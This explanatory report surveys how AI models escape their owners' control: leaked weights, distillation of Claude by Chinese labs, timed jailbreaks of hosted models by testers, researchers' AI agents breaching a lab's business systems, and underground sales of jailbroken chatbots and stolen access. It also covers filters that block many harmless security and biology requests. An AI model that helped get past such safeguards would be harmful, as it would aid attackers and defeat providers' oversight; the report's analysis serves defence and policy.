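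Those three figures can't all be right, because 121% more orders at a 64% lower price would bring in about 20% less money. The study estimated changes in logarithms but treated them as ordinary percentages. Converted properly, the estimates mean that prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 76%. Even the corrected numbers are rough, because the study compares only two categories of art. But the leak probably changed a market that NovelAI had never served.

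Meta announced LLaMA, a text model, on 24 February 2023 and offered its weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, whom it approved case by case. A week later, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan shared a link to the whole model. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak, and said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

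It isn't publicly known how many people had the weights by then. That June, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent Meta a letter asking how many researchers it had approved (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Meta (2023) said in July that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, but didn't say how many it had granted.

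If 1,000 people had been approved to receive the files, and each had a 1 in 500 chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. The odds are so much worse than for a game that has to be cracked because each recipient already had an unprotected copy and needed no skill to leak it.

Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code, and both complied. The takedowns didn't stop people from exchanging copies directly. In July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to the public for research and commercial use. It cited the demand for the first model and argued that openness was safer because more people could find and fix problems. The leak may have made that decision easier, but Meta didn't give it as a reason.

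Mistral, a French AI company, had shared an early model with only a few customers. Around 28 January 2024 someone posted it on Hugging Face under the name "miqu-1-70b", and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model, which may have helped Mistral trace the leak but didn't prevent it.

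Mensch did not demand the model's removal, and joked that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was an old one it had built from Llama 2. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in most of the community's early tests.

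| Model | Who was supposed to have the weights | How they leaked | Time to leak | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, 2022 | NovelAI (number of staff not public) | Hackers attacked its server | Three days after launch | Later published the weights of its oldest anime model |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers (number not public) | A 4chan user shared a link | One week after the announcement | Sent takedown notices, then released Llama 2 openly |
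| Mistral's "miqu", 2024 | A few early customers (number not public) | A customer's employee posted it | Not public, but on two sites within a day | Left it online |

NovelAI eventually published a model for research and personal use, presumably the one the hackers took. By then the company was selling newer models. All three companies therefore ended up tolerating free copies of a model they had tried to restrict, or giving away a better one.

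### Why the flagship models have stayed in

The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run on servers that the companies own or rent from a few cloud providers, and that they control. Biddle and colleagues excluded secrets of this kind from their argument about copying, and so far the exclusion looks justified. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in 2026 gained access to a service but did not get a copy of the model.

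But some thefts would not appear in the public record. The three leaks above became known because somebody wanted strangers to have the files. A government that stole a flagship model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the company might never notice it.

Two security cases in October 2026 came close enough to a model leak to worry the labs. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), researchers at the startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but, it said, no weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme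 for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

In the other case, an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October after being accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to its weights. In both cases the reassurance comes from the company, which has an interest in giving it. Still, the intrusion at Anthropic suggests that a lab can protect its weights better than it protects its payroll.

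Anthropic has been less successful at protecting its source code. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a packaging error led the company to publish about 500,000 lines of the code behind Claude Code, its programming tool. The code directs the model but doesn't include its weights. Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that this version stayed up.

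Model weights are harder to steal quickly than code because they are much larger. Half a million lines of code might take up 20 megabytes, while the weights of a very large model can fill a terabyte. If a company limits the data leaving its secure systems to one megabyte a second, the code gets out in 20 seconds but the weights take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security for its most capable models. It said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, but that they were not designed to stop the most sophisticated insiders or a state determined to break in.

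The best-known public standard for this work is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, breaking into the building and exploiting software flaws, and defines five levels of security. The first level can stop amateurs, the third should withstand criminal gangs and many insiders, and only the fifth is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company can use these levels to specify which attackers it expects to keep out, rather than just calling its weights "secure".

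A leaked flagship model would also be harder to use than a pirated game. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, which took up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, several times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Compressed versions, such as Mistral's leaked model, need much less. Most people couldn't run a flagship much larger than LLaMA at home, but a company with a data centre could run it and sell access.

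### No way to take a model back

A developer can stop supporting a model or ask websites to remove it, but neither step affects the copies people have already downloaded. Meta replaced Llama with a new model in its own chatbots in April 2026, but every copy of Llama downloaded before then still runs.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. It examines a 4chan community that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Members had shared links to 4,216 models that were still accessible, including 1,451 that their publishers described as sexual. Many were small add-ons to popular open-weight image models. The study found that people were actively using the sexual models, which overwhelmingly targeted female celebrities, and that such models were hard to remove from the internet permanently. It recommends that platforms focus on stopping people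 from publishing harmful models.

Hardly anyone would steal the original LLaMA now that better models exist, but a model that can produce abusive images of a real person can still do harm after better ones appear.

Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so developers have tried to make them harder to remove, with mixed results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined two defences and found that small changes in the test could make a defence that had looked durable fail. A developer who tries only a few attacks can therefore greatly overestimate how durable a defence is.

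A more encouraging approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material related to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models still performed normally on other subjects. They resisted attempts to teach them the missing material over as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), far more than earlier defences had withstood. These results don't show what would happen with more training or much larger models. The models could also still use dangerous information supplied with a question.

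Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that people would remove the safeguards, so its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. That version still did worse than o3, a hosted model OpenAI already sold, and OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe enough to release. This is a better test than asking whether a safeguard can be broken, because it measures what people would gain by breaking it. However, a much stronger model might fail the test.

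### What a licence can do

Licences work quite well against companies that are easy to find and sue. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but Fortune (2023) reported that its licence requires any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission first. Only a handful of companies are that big, and Meta knows who they are, so one of them could hardly build Llama 2 into a popular product without Meta finding out.

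Meta's rules also banned military use, and that ban was much harder to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a military tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. The researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had described the tool in a paper that June. Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy.

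By then Meta could do little more. It had no account to close, and an American company is unlikely to succeed in enforcing a software licence against a foreign army. Meta learned of the project only after the researchers had written about it, and a more secretive group might have gone unnoticed. Meta also played down the importance of a single outdated model, given how much China was spending on AI. That is a fair point about ChatBIT, but it doesn't make the ban more effective.

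Days after the report, Meta announced that American government agencies and contractors could use Llama for national security work. The ban on military use therefore no longer applied to every army. Law-abiding defence contractors had probably obeyed the ban, so the change was likely to matter more to the American side than to the Chinese researchers.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains another model on a hosted model's answers to a large number of questions. This is similar to filming a cinema screen, which copies a film without breaking its encryption.

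Distillation can be cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The project, called Alpaca, cost less than $600, and the resulting model behaved much like OpenAI's in early tests. It was far from a perfect copy, and the team soon took its public demonstration offline because it gave wrong and offensive answers. Unlike filming a movie in a cinema, which captures the whole film, distillation requires an existing model to improve, in this case LLaMA.

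Distillation is common and often legitimate, since AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the lab was trying to copy |
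|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, using a computer and interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and avoiding politically sensitive ones |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but its 150,000 were still almost three times the number of examples used to train Alpaca. Across all three, the accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns such as thousands of similar questions from accounts that shared payment methods.

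Anthropic also says it caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab can reuse its distillation operation on the next model, unlike a pirate with a camera, who has to film each new release from the beginning.

Earlier that month, OpenAI and Google had made complaints similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling American models, and Google reported a campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to copy its reasoning.

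Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" from technical records, supported in some cases by other companies' observations. Its post describes those records but doesn't include them, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the totals. Anthropic also argues that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that export controls on chips are therefore working better than they seem. That may be right, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them. Anthropic sells Claude and supports those controls, so it would benefit if people believed the claim.

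The accusations drew criticism as well as sympathy. Fortune (2026) questioned where standard industry practice begins. Critics, including Elon Musk, pointed out that Anthropic had itself taken other people's work. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That history makes Anthropic's complaint awkward, but it didn't entitle the labs to use false accounts. Anthropic bases its complaint on its terms of service and its ban on selling Claude in China, and the labs broke both if its allegations are accurate.

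OpenAI had similarly suspected DeepSeek of copying in 2025. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on the output of OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it used might contain text those models had generated. This is plausible because the web contains a lot of AI-generated text, which also makes deliberate copying harder to prove.

Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Whoever trains the copy decides which limits it has. Anthropic also says DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own model to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek added a restriction that Claude didn't have, and it was free to leave out Claude's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

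The labs can make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the types of account that fraudsters use most, and it shares warning signs with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because paying customers have to be able to see the answers, just as a cinema audience has to be able to see a film that someone may be recording. Anthropic can hide Claude's full reasoning and show only the answer, but Moonshot reportedly tried to reconstruct the reasoning.

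By September 2026, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Martindale also noted that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that labs can buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties. A lab that does this needs no false accounts, and the conversations may come from ordinary customers whom the provider has no reason to ban.

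## How well do the safeguards on hosted AI models hold against jailbreaks?

Expert testers can still jailbreak some of the best-protected hosted models, but it now takes them hours or days, compared with ten minutes for one older model. A provider that learns of a jailbreak can repair the model for every user at once. Anthropic did so in June 2026, after the US government blocked its newest models over a jailbreak that the company considered minor. The repair also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

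### Why hosting helps

According to Shevlane, a developer that restricts access to an AI system has to limit what people can do with it and stop them from escaping those limits by altering the system or taking it apart. Hosting the system largely prevents such tampering, but the developer still has to limit what people can do with it, because a jailbreak is only a message and customers have to be able to send messages.

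Hosting makes a successful jailbreak easier to stop. A cracked game keeps working on its owner's computer even if the publisher improves the protection on later copies. But once the provider of a hosted model blocks a jailbreak, the customer has no old copy of the model to go back to.

"Break once, break everywhere" therefore applies to a jailbreak only until the provider discovers and fixes it. Posting a jailbreak online helps other users but also alerts the provider, so anyone with a valuable one has a reason to keep it secret or sell it privately.

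### How long experts need

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they tried.

AISI timed how long its experts took to jailbreak two leading models, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But seven hours is only about one working day, much less than the month or so that the first version of Denuvo kept crackers out.

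The 40-fold difference comes from comparing only two models, so it isn't a general rate of improvement. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models. Even on a well-defended model, its testers usually found jailbreaking much easier outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

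Tests in 2026 followed the same pattern. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to comply with cyberattack requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For the next model, GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

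### Bounties and hired testers

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to try to bypass its safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a bounty programme run with the company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to make a model complete realistic attack tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would show that the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the skill.

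| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers within hours, some multi-step work later |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days | Several jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
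| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one task | No jailbreak |

The public bounty was a weaker test than its 100,000 attempts make it sound. If Anthropic's estimate of 1,000 hours is right, the average attempt took 36 seconds, so many people probably tried something quick and moved on. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part, but it acknowledges that they couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. The private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, but it was short, and Anthropic's identity checks limited the number of attempts.

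Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of a set of short tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, but only 5% on Fable 5. Many of those tasks were simple, and Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% rate a significant weakness.

AISI got further in about two days than the public did in 1,000 hours. Its testers got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and sometimes to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long operation. At launch, Anthropic said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", meaning long jobs that the model carries out by itself. That statement does not cover shorter requests, on which AISI's jailbreak already worked in more than one area.

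Anthropic never claimed that the safeguards were unbreakable. It expected them to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Studies outside the company also found that the safeguards were strong but had gaps. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed, familiar tricks almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies.

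Security testers at 0DIN counted how many already known jailbreaks still worked on each new Claude model, and found 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew the model before the testers finished.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released its new model in two forms on 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of approved organisations working on cyber defence got Mythos 5, which had fewer.

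A hacker claimed almost immediately to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was unimpressed with the safeguards, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order cited national security powers but didn't explain the specific concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its older models stayed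 available.

The order was an export control, which governments more often apply to goods and technology sent abroad. US export rules can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains why the order reached Anthropic's own staff. In its client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models. The firm suggested that AI companies might now need to find out their users' nationalities.

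The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

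Critics objected that the order punished useful work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said Anthropic wasn't paying her. She thought the requests were defensive, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to fulfil them without making it worse at fixing bugs. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained that officials without technical training had spent months hearing about models that can "craft cyber attacks", and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code. Others accused the government of overreach, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

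If Anthropic's comparison is accurate, Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from another model. The government could still reasonably worry about what else might get past the same filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A small failure in the safeguards may be the only warning before a large one. But suspending the model for everyone was a disruptive way to investigate, and by the same standard the government would have had to suspend GPT-5.5, for which AISI had found a universal jailbreak.

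Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to a Reuters source cited in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). This version of Anthropic's model had fewer safeguards, but it returned first because the government trusted the organisations using it. OpenAI said the same day that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The public had used it for three days before losing access for 19.

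### Whether the repair held

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic had trained it specifically on the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that the US Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

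A filter that blocks 99% of jailbreak attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a provider that sees one customer trigger the same filter 99 times has good reason to close the account. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

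The best later evidence on Fable 5 comes from the research organisation FAR.AI, which tested four hosted models and published the results on 29 July. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's software combined known jailbreak methods into several hundred thousand prompts on topics including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, and estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

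It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every field cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

So Fable 5's safeguards as a whole were still holding four weeks after its return. FAR.AI didn't report separately on Amazon's technique, though, so Anthropic is still the only source for the 99% figure. An expert would also need to spend a different amount from the $14,000, because FAR.AI was simulating an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, it found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AISI's specialists had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch, while FAR.AI's software found none in the released version. OpenAI's repairs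 may explain part of that difference.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

A filter can catch more attacks if it also blocks more harmless requests that look like attacks. Anthropic does this on purpose and calls the extra blocking a "safety margin". It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic later published a list of what the cybersecurity filters should block and allow. They should always block clearly criminal work such as writing ransomware, and for now they also block penetration tests that companies order on their own systems. They should allow debugging and the repair of known flaws. Anthropic would like to allow most of the low-risk work in between, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but it still blocks a large share of it as a safety margin. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak got past the filters only for work within this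 margin.

Fable 5 usually passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8. In the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), Dianne Penn of Anthropic gave the example of a college student asking for help finding flaws in code.

Anthropic reports that at launch, Fable 5's filters came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions. In tests with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, the model refused 0.01% when other software called it directly and 0.49% on Anthropic's own website. These refusal rates are much lower partly because they measure something different. If the filters divert a request to Opus 4.8 and it answers, the test presumably doesn't count a refusal, even though the customer didn't get the model they chose. The 5% figure also includes requests that the filters were right to divert.

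Nearly all of the diverted sessions are probably innocent. Suppose the filters divert 5% of a million sessions, or 50,000, and one session in 10,000 is an attack. Even if the filters catch all 100 attacks, the other 49,900 diverted sessions belong to people who meant no harm. The attack rate is invented, but any small rate would give a similar result.

Those people are concentrated in certain fields. *Claude Fable 5*, by CovertSwarm, a security firm that tried the model, points out that an ordinary office worker would hardly notice the 5%, but for someone in security "that 5% is the job". Biologists were affected at least as badly, because at launch Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. The customers who could benefit most from the model's new abilities in these fields could use them only if Anthropic approved them for a version with fewer safeguards.

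Anthropic admitted that the new classifier in its June repair flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a new rate. Business customers also lose some privacy, because Anthropic now keeps their conversations with its strongest models for 30 days to look for jailbreaks.

### What a repair can't undo

Anthropic can change its filters to stop people from reusing a jailbreak, but it can't take back an answer the model has already given. The user can save, use and share that answer, as they could with a pirated game.

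How much a quick repair helps depends on how many successful uses it takes to do serious harm. Suppose 50 people a day use a jailbreak, and each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a disaster. If the provider repairs the model after 20 days, there will have been 1,000 uses, and the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If the provider repairs it after two days, there will have been 100 uses, and the chance is about 10%. Preventing nine-tenths of the uses would be an excellent result against spam or petty fraud, but a 10% chance of a disaster is still far too high.

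A provider has a better chance of stepping in before harm is done if the attack takes many steps. In one Anthropic test that involved no attempt to evade the safeguards, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser, but only after 27 turns on average. That may be early enough to interrupt a long operation against a company's network, but it would be too late to stop the model from answering a dangerous question in one turn. AISI got single answers from Fable 5 within hours but couldn't reliably get it through long operations, so the safeguards were weakest against requests for single answers, where repairing them later helps least.

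The provider also has to know about the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers were not trying to attack anyone, and Anthropic eventually saw their report. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service would keep a jailbreak secret. Anthropic now invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, and it stores conversations for 30 days, which gives it a chance to find others itself. Even with Amazon's report, Anthropic took 18 days from the government's order to announce a tested repair. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone during that time, so nobody could misuse it.

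An attacker blocked by Fable 5's safeguards can try Grok 4.5 for the price of a restaurant meal. FAR.AI argues that security across the industry therefore depends heavily on the accessible models with the weakest safeguards. That is true for anything those models can do. If only the most capable models can do something, their safeguards still matter, at least until other models catch up.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4 and depends partly on what an attacker could do without the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have rated high, but one that finds it today rates 0 because every security scanner already looks for it. To prevent the harm from that early discovery, a safeguard would have had to hold until the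 software's owners had found and fixed the flaw.

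## Who sells jailbreaks, stolen accounts and forbidden access?

People who can't get what they want from an AI company can often pay someone else for it. Criminals sell chatbots that supposedly have no limits, thieves sell access to other customers' accounts, and resellers in China offer American models that aren't officially available there. Some of these products are not what the seller claims. Many run on an AI company's own service, so the company can cut them off if it finds the accounts they use.

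Nobody knows how large the trade is. Sellers don't publish their sales, and most figures come from AI companies and security firms, which see only part of the trade and may benefit from making it look large. These companies usually count advertisements, accounts or servers, none of which reliably shows how many customers there are.

### Chatbots sold as uncensored

*Malla* (2024), a study of criminal chatbots, collected 25 listings from nine underground markets and forums between April and October 2023. Two of the products, FraudGPT and WormGPT, appeared in July 2023 at €90 and €109 a month, when an ordinary chatbot subscription cost about $20.

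The researchers obtained the source code of some services and found that four of them ran on only three models, so at least two sellers were offering the same model under different names. They also found three jailbreaks in the code, which means some subscribers were paying partly for text that anyone could have copied.

The listings give asking prices but not sales figures. If each of the 25 services charged €100 a month, their combined monthly revenue would be €25,000 with ten customers each or €2.5 million with 1,000 each, and the published evidence is consistent with both totals.

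Some later products were mislabelled. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers called an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The big AI companies were therefore still receiving its customers' requests and could stop answering them, though the customers may have thought they were out of those companies' reach.

Google also judged that the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025 and made cybercrime easier for people with little skill or money. But in May 2026 it reported that criminals and state-backed hackers were still using ordinary commercial models, often through pools of accounts, so the underground tools evidently hadn't replaced those models.

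### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using stolen keys to break into its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. A key is a code that identifies a paying customer's software, so anyone who steals one can use the service at that customer's expense. *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security* (Grande, 2025) reports that the court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. The filings became public on 10 January 2025.

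Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. In late February it named four of the people it accused: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made images with them. Many of these were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

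Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. It also accuses three users, apparently living in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, only of unauthorized access, since they don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

The closest thing to a customer count is a claim, in an email to Microsoft's lawyers, that one of the services had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft received several such messages after the seizure, some from suspected members trying to blame one another, so the number may be exaggerated.

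Microsoft's complaint relies on laws against computer crime, racketeering and trademark abuse, and on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Denuvo later used to sue the game cracker voices38. The DMCA claim looked uncertain because the Copyright Office and most district courts that had ruled on such questions had read the ban on circumvention narrowly. But Microsoft needed the DMCA much less than Denuvo did, because computer crime law more obviously covers using a stolen key to enter someone else's computers.

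Microsoft also identified people more easily. It named four defendants about two months after suing, while Denuvo still couldn't identify voices38 after a similar time. A game cracker works on a private computer, whereas Storm-2139 had to send every request to Microsoft's own machines. Its members also started accusing each other once the case was public.

The case has had few public results. Microsoft traced two more people, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois and said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, records the seizure of the group's domains but no arrest, conviction or judgment. The list includes arrests in Nigeria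 and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases, so it would probably have included any from this one. The allegations against the four remain unproven.

### Claude for sale in Beijing

Resale into China is more open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing, six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that such resellers advertise openly, accept yuan through the usual Chinese payment apps, and forward each request through accounts registered abroad.

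Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government, but Feldman describes it as the American companies' own rule. The usual penalty for resellers is therefore a closed account.

*중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column, puts the resale price at about 10% of the official one. At that rate a customer gets $1,000 worth of Claude for $100, and a reseller who had paid the full price would lose $900. The owner of a stolen key or credit card may be covering the difference, or the AI company may be, if the reseller is exploiting free trials or splitting one subscription among many people. The reseller may also be selling the customers' conversations or secretly giving them a cheaper model.

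The best technical evidence on the scale of the trade comes from the security firm Team Cymru, which scanned for relays. These are servers that pass customers' requests to American models and hide where the requests came from. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days and later more than 80,000. Some of the increase may be due to the longer search. Relays also range from businesses to a few colleagues sharing an account, so not every relay belongs to a seller.

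Team Cymru examined one group of 304 relays more closely. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, about 13 per relay, and uploaded about 14 terabytes over eight days in late August. An address may belong to one person or a whole office. The firm couldn't read the requests, so it doesn't know what the customers wanted.

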